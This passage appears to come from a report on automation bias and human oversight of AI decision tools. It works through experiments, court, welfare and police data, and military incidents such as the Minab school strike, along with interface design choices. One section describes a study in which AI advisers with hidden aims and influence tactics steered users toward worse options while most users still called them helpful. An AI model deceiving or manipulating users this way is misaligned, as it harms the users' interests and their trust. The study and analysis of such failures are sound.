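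A simple calculation shows why this property matters more than how convincing an explanation sounds. Let m be the machine's accuracy. Suppose that every right answer comes with a convincing explanation, and that a share v of wrong answers does too. Then

P(right, given a convincing explanation) = m / [m + (1 − m) × v].

| Share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation (v) | Chance that a convincingly explained answer is right, if m = 90% |
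|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 0% | 100% |

If the machine can defend a wrong answer as well as a right one, the operator can't use the quality of its defence to tell them apart, and should trust the answer as much as before. v was close to zero for people who looked at the drawn route in the maze, but it is close to 100% for a clinician who can't interpret a heatmap. v therefore depends on the operator as well as the machine, and a more eloquent model could raise it.

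Explanations can sometimes also help by prompting people to reconsider the question. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of lay people reading radiology reports, found tasks that both the AI and unaided readers got wrong. The AI's explanations for these incorrect predictions gave readers something to disagree with, and the judgments of readers who saw them shifted toward the correct answer.

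### Conversations with current chatbots

The heatmap experiment ended in January 2023, and the maze experiment used a simulated AI, so neither tests how people respond to fluent text from a current chatbot. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) comes closer. In March and April 2026, 342 students at a Chinese university answered reasoning questions, some alone and some with ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT recorded their own answer, then consulted the chatbot for up to three turns and answered again.

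Ren's students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Recording an answer first did not protect them as well as it did Yan's trainee teachers, who reproduced wrong advice in full 25.8% of the time. The tasks and definitions differ, and some of Ren's students may have made the same mistake as ChatGPT before consulting it. But they also talked with ChatGPT between their two answers, and it could respond to their doubts.

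Another group completed a short reflection exercise between the conversation and the final answer. They accepted 39.7% of incorrect recommendations, although the advice was about as accurate in both groups. Ren reports that the exercise did not make students reject AI advice wholesale. It also brought their reported reliance on ChatGPT closer to their actual behaviour, which suggests that unacknowledged influence like that in Anthropic's trial can be partly corrected. An exercise about relying on AI may also make students suspicious of the advice, and this effect could be weaker in people who see the same exercise every day.

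Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers, unlike Anthropic's agent, did not have to be honest. The 233 participants consulted the advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some of these also used established influence tactics.

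Advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, so users' satisfaction is a poor test of whether an adviser serves their interests. Because the researchers had defined a best option, these results come much closer to overreliance than those of Anthropic's trial.

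### Length and expressed doubt

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

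Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this advantage to how much information the AI could present quickly. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI limited to human message length and writing speed. This suggests that length and speed matter, but the restriction changed both together. It also limited how much information the AI could provide, so the result does not show that padding an answer makes it more persuasive. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to compare short and long answers that contain the same facts.

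Designers could also have an AI express doubt about a particular answer, which is more specific than a general admission that it can be wrong, like the one Holbrook's robot made. Whether this helps depends on which answers carry the doubt. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task, the words "I'm not sure" lower acceptance of right answers from 95% to 90% and of wrong answers from 60% to 40%. If a machine that is right 90% of the time adds those words to all of its 1,000 answers, people make 45 fewer correct decisions when it is right and 20 more when it is wrong.

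Now suppose the machine adds the words only to the 100 wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. The wording and its effect on each reader are the same as before, but people now lose 5 correct decisions and gain 20, for a net gain of 15 instead of a net loss of 25. An experiment that assigns expressions of doubt at random can measure how strongly people react to them, but whether a designer should use them also depends on how closely they coincide with the machine's errors.

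## Evidence from systems in use

It is usually hard to tell what staff in courts, police forces and armies would have decided without the machine, because these institutions rarely plant errors in its advice or choose who sees which display, as experimenters can. Occasionally a new law or a software fault creates something close to an experiment.

### A recommendation added to Kentucky's bail calls

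After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then sets bail within a few minutes. The employee also calculates a risk score from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether the defendant will be rearrested or miss court. The judge hears only the risk level, which is low for scores of 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

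In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Judges already had the risk information, so the law changed little except to add a recommendation. Albright used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to measure its effect.

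Before the law took effect, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. That share then rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half.

Some of the rise may have come from the information in the risk level, which the law also obliged judges to consider and which some had previously ignored. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a threshold. The table shows how much more often judges waived money bail for those on the lower-risk side.

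| Threshold | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so the second row reflects only the risk level. If judges heard the level in a share ω of cases before the law and in every case afterwards, then

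7.9 = ω × 9.9,

which makes ω about 80%. At the upper threshold, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" can have been worth at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points. The extra 20% of judges who now heard it therefore account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants just above the threshold, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

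The range does not account for sampling error, and the data cover less than three months before the law. The two-point change in the second row was not statistically significant, so the 80% is a rough estimate. But Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these people were low risk without a score, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

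### Whether the judges were avoiding blame

Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state had recommended release. Judges could already learn the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. She infers that it must have changed their incentives. This is the default account that McLaughlin and Spiess model.

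Explanations other than fear of blame also fit. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, since it came from the legislature, or to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. A software supplier's suggestion, with no statute behind it, might have had less effect.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides a second test of the blame account. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after. Their decisions changed with their exposure to criticism, as it predicts, while the rate of misconduct by defendants barely changed. However, a judge who wanted to look tough on crime would behave the same way, because detaining a high-risk defendant is both the recommended decision and the tough one.

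Albright also cites a study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose release rate halved after its software stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changing the predictions.

These findings do not show automation bias in the strict sense, because nobody established that the additional lenient decisions were wrong. The legislature had set the threshold so that 90% of cases qualified for a lenient recommendation, when judges were waiving money bail in 32%. A stricter threshold applied to the same scores could have pushed judges the other way. The result is evidence that whoever turns a score into a recommendation influences the decision.

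Risk tools may influence judges' decisions without changing how many people are jailed. American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed them. This is compatible with Albright's finding, since a defendant who can pay bail goes home whether or not a judge requires it.

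### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to identify mistaken recommendations, which the Kentucky records do not allow. Staff on the county's hotline decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

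For a while, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about the family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as, or close to, the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to the county providing services, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Scores that were too high made little difference to the investigation rate, except in the top band. The difference may arise because missing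 a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers often corrected the tool, but the figures show only that workers used other information, not that they noticed anything wrong with a score. Someone who never looked at the score would also investigate truly high-risk families more often than others. The evidence that staff paid attention to the tool is that, after its introduction, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% for cases whose recalculated score met the threshold for the mandatory label.

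The 57% overstates overreliance, because staff would have investigated many of those families without any label. They investigated about 45% of all cases, and the wrongly labelled ones were probably riskier than average, since most of the errors were small, so the label may have raised the rate by only a few percentage points.

The recalculated scores also sometimes used details that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. If an investigation uncovered these details, the new score could make the original worker look more perceptive than they had been. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

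The display showed a number and sometimes a label, but not the reasons or facts behind the score. Staff could still open the family's records, which held the correct information, and they had experience of deciding without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped. They are unsure whether listing the tool's inputs would have exposed the zeros or discouraged staff from opening the records. A worker hired after 2016 might have done worse, because they would never have learned to judge a case without a score.

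The hotline staff had more information to check the machine's recommendations against than Kentucky's judges did, who had only a few minutes on the phone. The contrast fits the idea that people correct a machine when checking is easy, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test it.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too light but discounted those that were too heavy. The hotline staff did the opposite, correcting low scores more readily than high ones.

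### What a low override rate can show

Many agencies publish only how often staff overrule a system. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can override its score, but according to ABC News they accept it 95% of the time. Of the women entered into the system, 274 have been killed, including dozens it had rated as being at low or no risk.

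In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi* reports that in most cases staff seem to accept the tool's rating by default. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study that covers RisCanvi, argues that the human oversight the European Union's AI Act requires is ineffective in practice.

A low override rate can support that conclusion only in combination with the system's accuracy. With m, a and w standing, as before, for the machine's accuracy, the share of right outputs that staff accept and the overreliance rate, the acceptance rate is

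A = m × a + (1 − m) × w.

Since a cannot exceed 1, the overreliance rate must be at least

w ≥ (A − m) / (1 − m).

For an acceptance rate of 95%, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Lowest possible overreliance rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 88% |

Staff who accept 95% of a system's outputs might be catching every error if the system is right 95% of the time, but if it is right 80% of the time, they must be accepting at least three-quarters of its errors.

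A single VioGén risk score can't clearly be called right or wrong. A woman rated as low risk may be killed even if the rating was reasonable, because low risk still means some risk. To show that officers relied too much on the system, researchers would need to know what else the officers had learned about each woman and whether it pointed to greater danger.

The accuracy figures for RisCanvi are confusing. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives a sensitivity of 77%, which it explains as 77 in every 100 prisoners rated medium or high risk going on to reoffend. Eticas Foundation writes that 42.7% of prisoners with those ratings did not reoffend, which would mean that 57.3% did. The two statements can't both be true of the same group.

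They are consistent if both sites have reversed the figures. Sensitivity normally means the share of reoffenders whom a test flags. The 42.7% is exactly 100% minus a specificity of 57.3%, and AlgorithmWatch reports a specificity of 57%. So the tool probably gave a medium or high rating to 77% of those who reoffended and 42.7% of those who did not. If 10 in every 100 released prisoners reoffend, it would flag about 8 of them and 38 of the other 90. More than four in five flagged prisoners would be false alarms.

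Even this does not show that staff should overrule RisCanvi more often. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If so, staff who used their own judgment instead would make about as many mistakes and keep more people in prison.

People who frequently override an algorithm can make worse decisions than if they had always followed it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

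An agency's override rate could also look acceptable on average while some people benefit less than others from a favourable score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an early version of Albright's Kentucky research, in which judges overrode the low-risk and moderate-risk ratings of black defendants more often than those of white defendants.

Coding agents often ask permission before running a command, and their approval rates have the same weakness in a more extreme form. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, while someone who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%, including the one harmful request, which could delete a database.

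### Arrests and shootdowns

Reports of individual failures usually omit cases in which someone rejected a wrong recommendation, because nothing happened and nobody investigated. The reports therefore show that operators can accept a machine's errors, but not how often they do. They also rarely show whether a different display would have helped.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had searched driving-licence photographs and returned his as a possible match for a man on the shop's security video. The report sent to detectives warned prominently that the result was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up for a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him. The warning did not prevent the arrest, and the line-up seemed to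 confirm the match independently. But a face that software has chosen for its similarity is likely to look right to a witness too.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them and had about a minute to decide. In April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. A Pentagon review found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust it. Accepting the Tornado's classification was a commission error, but the operators' training and the one-minute limit left them little chance to do anything else.

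In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet returning to its aircraft carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's watch believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew identified the one they hit as an enemy anti-ship missile.

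No machine had recommended firing. But the crew wrongly believed that the identification systems were working, so they took "unknown" to mean a probable threat. That would have been a reasonable inference if the systems had worked, because a friendly jet would almost always have appeared as friendly. Since they were not working, the tag carried hardly any information. The crew treated the absence of a signal as evidence, as people do when they make omission errors.

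The main example of people disregarding correct output is from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's recorded data showed that the aircraft was climbing, which the display made hard to see, and that it was transmitting a civilian code. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft. It is unclear whether the crew rejected the correct data or never took it in.

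### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. One of them described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10%.

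The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts still conflict, and neither clearly describes the screen that officers saw.

If the officers' account is accurate, what the check could reveal matters more than how short it was. Confirming that a target is male exposes an error only when the system has marked a woman, and spending ten minutes on the same question would be no better. The officer also described approving dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, a hundred would take 33 minutes, so lack of time does not by itself explain why the checks were so short.

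"Policy" may be a more accurate word for this than "bias". An officer whose orders require only a check of the target's sex can follow them while believing the system makes many mistakes. The decision to trust the machine would then lie with whoever set the procedure.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The American military was using the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, and many early accounts blamed AI for the strike.

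The failure began years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that American records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

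Maven then appears to have passed the old error on. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, that the system recommended the site as a target. The same sources said some personnel at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) also lists excessive trust in AI, outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images among the causes.

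Outdated data is still more likely to be the main cause. A planner using the same database without AI would also have found an Iranian military building listed there. Automation bias contributed only if people would otherwise have made a check that exposed the error. The earlier reviews suggest that an ordinary check might not have exposed it. But there was also an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone started it.

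Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, describes a CNN report that senior officials received warnings that the target intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were built into the target-development platform and that officials ignored them for "expediency". CNN relied on three unnamed sources.

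If both sets of reports are right, people accepted the software's recommendation but dismissed its warning. General trust in machines can't explain both, but pressure for speed can, because accepting the recommendation saved time and heeding the warning would have taken time. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared targets in advance, so 86 seconds is not the time spent on each target. But the number of targets gives an idea of how many checks a commander would have had to delay the campaign to make.

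Little is known about the display. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which weapons, so it is a recommendation display for at least part of the task. It is not public whether the entry for the school showed the age of its data or whether a warning appeared beside the recommendation.

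Accounts also differ on what the AI did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to O'Connor. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, automation bias could have played a part, since it can only occur when a human makes the decision.

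### A chatbot's error in an official format

A near miss during the same war gives clearer evidence about the effect of presentation. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence of events.

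According to four anonymous sources cited by CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

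The report looked like an ordinary military document, and its familiar format apparently made the claim look like conventional analysis. Its readers may not have realized that a machine was involved. If they did not, the analyst may have shown automation bias, but the readers were trusting what looked like a colleague's work, and any aversion they had to algorithms could not have protected them.

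Studies that compare advice labelled "AI" with advice labelled "human" have a weakness, because an organisation can remove the "AI" label by having a person forward the output. Something similar happened in Williams's arrest, where a line-up turned a software match into an identification by a witness. In each case, a human step that should have been an independent check made the machine's error more credible.

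The error came to light because someone went back to the original intelligence. Schuler notes that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so it is hard to say whether this check was routine or happened by chance.

### Why testimony and military experiments disagree

The Australian cadets ignored wrong labels, and the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's study approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI. But accounts from Gaza and Iran describe people approving a machine's targets with hardly any scrutiny. Some of this disagreement comes from how the evidence was obtained. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching and that nobody will die. Officers who speak to journalists may be unusually troubled by what they saw, or may want to shift responsibility to the software. A military defending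 its conduct has an incentive to emphasize human scrutiny.

The tasks also differ. Cadets had about 20 seconds for each clip, the same time the officer quoted by +972 gave to each target. But the cadets were watching the person they might shoot and could see whether he was holding a rifle, while Lavender's reported users were approving a classification based on data they mostly did not examine. The cadets also made 12 decisions, with no backlog and no superior waiting for a longer list.

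Commanders can also ask for a set number of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. Under a quota, an officer who rejects a doubtful target has to find another, so rejecting takes more work than approving. A time limit also restricts how many targets an officer can check. If each check takes five minutes, an officer with two hours for 60 targets can check at most 24, however little they trust the software.

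Orders can lead even an officer who distrusts AI to approve its recommendations. In the earlier model of a strike, the officer rated human intelligence as 90% reliable and AI intelligence as 80% reliable. The minimum for approval was 85%, so the officer approved only the strike based on human intelligence. If a commander's demand for targets doubles the value of destroying one, the minimum falls to 42.5% and the officer approves both. An experiment using the first minimum would record algorithm aversion, while someone watching the officer work under the second would see every AI recommendation approved, even though the officer's opinion of the AI had not changed.

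## Designing interfaces and oversight procedures

Before an operator opens the first case, designers and managers choose what the software may state about a person, what else appears on the screen, what happens if nobody responds, and how many cases each operator has to finish. Almost every choice that reduces overreliance takes more time or leads operators to reject more good advice.

### What the display states about a person

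Software that compares tax returns with bank records can find that someone's deposits exceed their declared income. Labeling that person a "suspected fraudster" on the screen adds a claim about intent, which the software didn't measure. A cautious designer would show only the finding, such as "deposits exceed declared income by 30%". The face-matching experiments support this restraint, because even randomly assigned labels changed how much evidence people required. Auditors can also check the figure against the documents, which they can't do with the label. The drawback is that the auditor has to work out what the mismatch means, and the software may be better at that.

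People can still turn a bare finding into an accusation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The software reported only that money was missing, but the people who relied on it found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software error.

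Recommending an action in addition to flagging a case makes sense only if the machine is accurate enough on that kind of case, as the break-even calculation for recommendations showed. However, using flags alone in Adam's hotline experiment weakened the influence of good advice as well as bad. A designer could have the machine recommend actions only where it has a good record, but operators might then read a missing recommendation as a warning, just as the crew of the USS Gettysburg took a missing "friendly" tag for a sign of a threat.

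The evidence for neutral wording, such as "score 14" instead of "dangerous", is mostly indirect. The labelling experiments compared correct labels with incorrect ones, not two wordings of the same finding, so they don't show how many errors a milder word would prevent. Neutral words can also acquire meaning through use. If every "category 3" leads to an arrest, staff will soon read "category 3" as "arrest". Changing a word is easy, but a bland label can hide urgency, so designers should test it like any other change.

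### Evidence beside the output

Operators can catch an error only if they see or know something that contradicts it, such as the drawn routes in the maze experiment or the family records in Allegheny County. A targeting display could show the age of the data, its source and any recorded objection, all of which would have mattered in Minab.

More evidence also means more to read. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The flight system produced so many alerts that the pilots had great difficulty recognising the stall, even though one of the alerts was a stall warning. Designers therefore have to choose which evidence to show, and the most useful evidence is whatever would look different if the output were wrong. The heatmaps in the pneumonia experiment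 took up space on the screen, but it is not clear that they would have looked different if the output had been wrong.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

The default determines what happens to any recommendation that nobody has time to check. The officer in the earlier example, who had two hours to review 60 targets, could check only 24. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, approving the remaining 36 by default would let through about 4 wrong targets, while holding them back would lose about 32 right ones. Holding back is the safer default for a planned strike, because the officer can return to those targets the next day.

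An operator facing an incoming missile has no such option. The judge's limit, J / (J + R), also applies here, with J as the harm of firing wrongly and R as the harm of wrongly holding fire. If R is nine times J, firing by default does less expected harm whenever the chance of a real missile is above 10%.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are weapon systems that can fire automatically unless a person stops them, but the two services have used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Navy training and doctrine favoured human decisions, with several sailors helping to identify each radar contact.

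The US Army's Patriot batteries shot down aircraft by mistake in 2003, as did the Navy's USS Vincennes in 1988. In some of the Patriot incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong classification, so a safer default would not have prevented them. Requiring confirmation added little protection because the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgment.

### The effort of rejecting a suggestion

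Many systems let the operator accept an output with one click but require a correction, a reason or a supervisor's approval to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work in an experiment with 2,784 participants, which the International AI Safety Report cites. Online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand but presented them as AI output. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

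People who had to enter the correct figure accepted more suggestions, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

Higher accuracy and more overreliance can occur together. The researchers scored seven tables, of which four had wrong suggestions and three had right ones. Suppose the extra work raised overreliance by 4 points and cut wrongful rejections by 10. Accuracy would then rise by

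(3 × 10 − 4 × 4) / 7 = 2 points.

If the machine were wrong only 5% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.3 points. An agency that made it laborious to reject recommendations could therefore report better accuracy while letting more of the machine's errors through.

One unusual table may account for much of the drop in wrongful rejections. Its suggestion was right, but only 21% of participants recognised this, because doing so required knowledge of emissions accounting. Having to supply a better figure may have made people reconsider rejecting a suggestion, or just discouraged them from rejecting it.

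Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects. The second group then has to read each rejected case afresh. Another solution is to ask operators for a one-line reason when they accept as well as when they reject. Accepting then no longer takes less effort than rejecting, but if 5% of outputs are wrong, 19 in every 20 reasons will be about outputs that were right.

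Two other changes, offering some participants a bonus for finishing in the top tenth and showing some three wrong suggestions at the start, made no detectable difference. Money did reduce overreliance in the maze experiment, but there participants were paid for every correct answer. The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of those difficult errors people would have made alone.

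### Forcing people to think first

Designers can also make operators stop or think before they can use the advice in every decision, an approach researchers call "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. In one, the suggestion appeared only after a 30-second wait. In another, participants had to click to see it. In the third, they answered before seeing it and could then revise.

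Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary display | Forced deliberation |
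|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced deliberation reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. The reduction was not significant when the researchers also counted the replacement. By that measure, participants followed wrong advice 30% of the time with ordinary displays and 26% with forced deliberation. Part of the benefit may also come from people who never clicked to see the suggestion and so could not follow it.

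Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the table implies that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forced deliberation. If forced deliberation adds 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, it breaks even at an AI error rate of 5/24, or 21%. By this rough estimate, it would lower the overall accuracy of people using a machine that is wrong 10% of the time. It could still be worthwhile if accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

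Participants rated the systems that forced deliberation as more complex than those that didn't (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Buçinca and colleagues also warn that the method mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. This was true when they counted both choices, but when they counted only the choice of which ingredient to remove, people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't both improved by about 20 points.

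A later test gives weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group identified the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

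The group that looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that considered changes, but no group, including the one that did both exercises, differed significantly from the group that did neither. One of the paper's statistical models links the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. This may be a coding error, because the model reverses the raw ranking of all four groups and makes the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones, as it would if it predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the corrected model would link the exercise to more accurate feedback.

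### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

A warning takes much less effort than forced deliberation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or more light cells, while a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 pictures, always those with one particular mix of colours. Only two answers were possible, so for the groups with AI, the error rate on those 10 pictures is the rate of overreliance.

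| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students, told that 20% of suggestions were wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 198 people online, told that AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 243 people online, given the same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, another group heard that 80% of the suggestions were correct and followed 20% of the wrong ones. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate instead of accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% is not statistically significant.

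The general warning probably helps a little. It seemed to work in the second experiment and fail in the third, but the two results are compatible, and their precision-weighted average is a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 16. In the third experiment, the warned group still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people without AI.

The participants then continued without the AI. The error rate on the same kind of picture was 6% among those who had never used it, 15% among those who had used it with a warning, and 24% among those who had used it without one. The paper concludes that warnings reduce the bias that remains after people stop using a faulty AI. That is plausible, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

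In the first experiment, the warning did not make people noticeably worse on pictures where the AI was right, but the task was so easy that they hardly needed its help. On a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject advice they need. People can also start to ignore warnings. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

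### Testing a display before people rely on it

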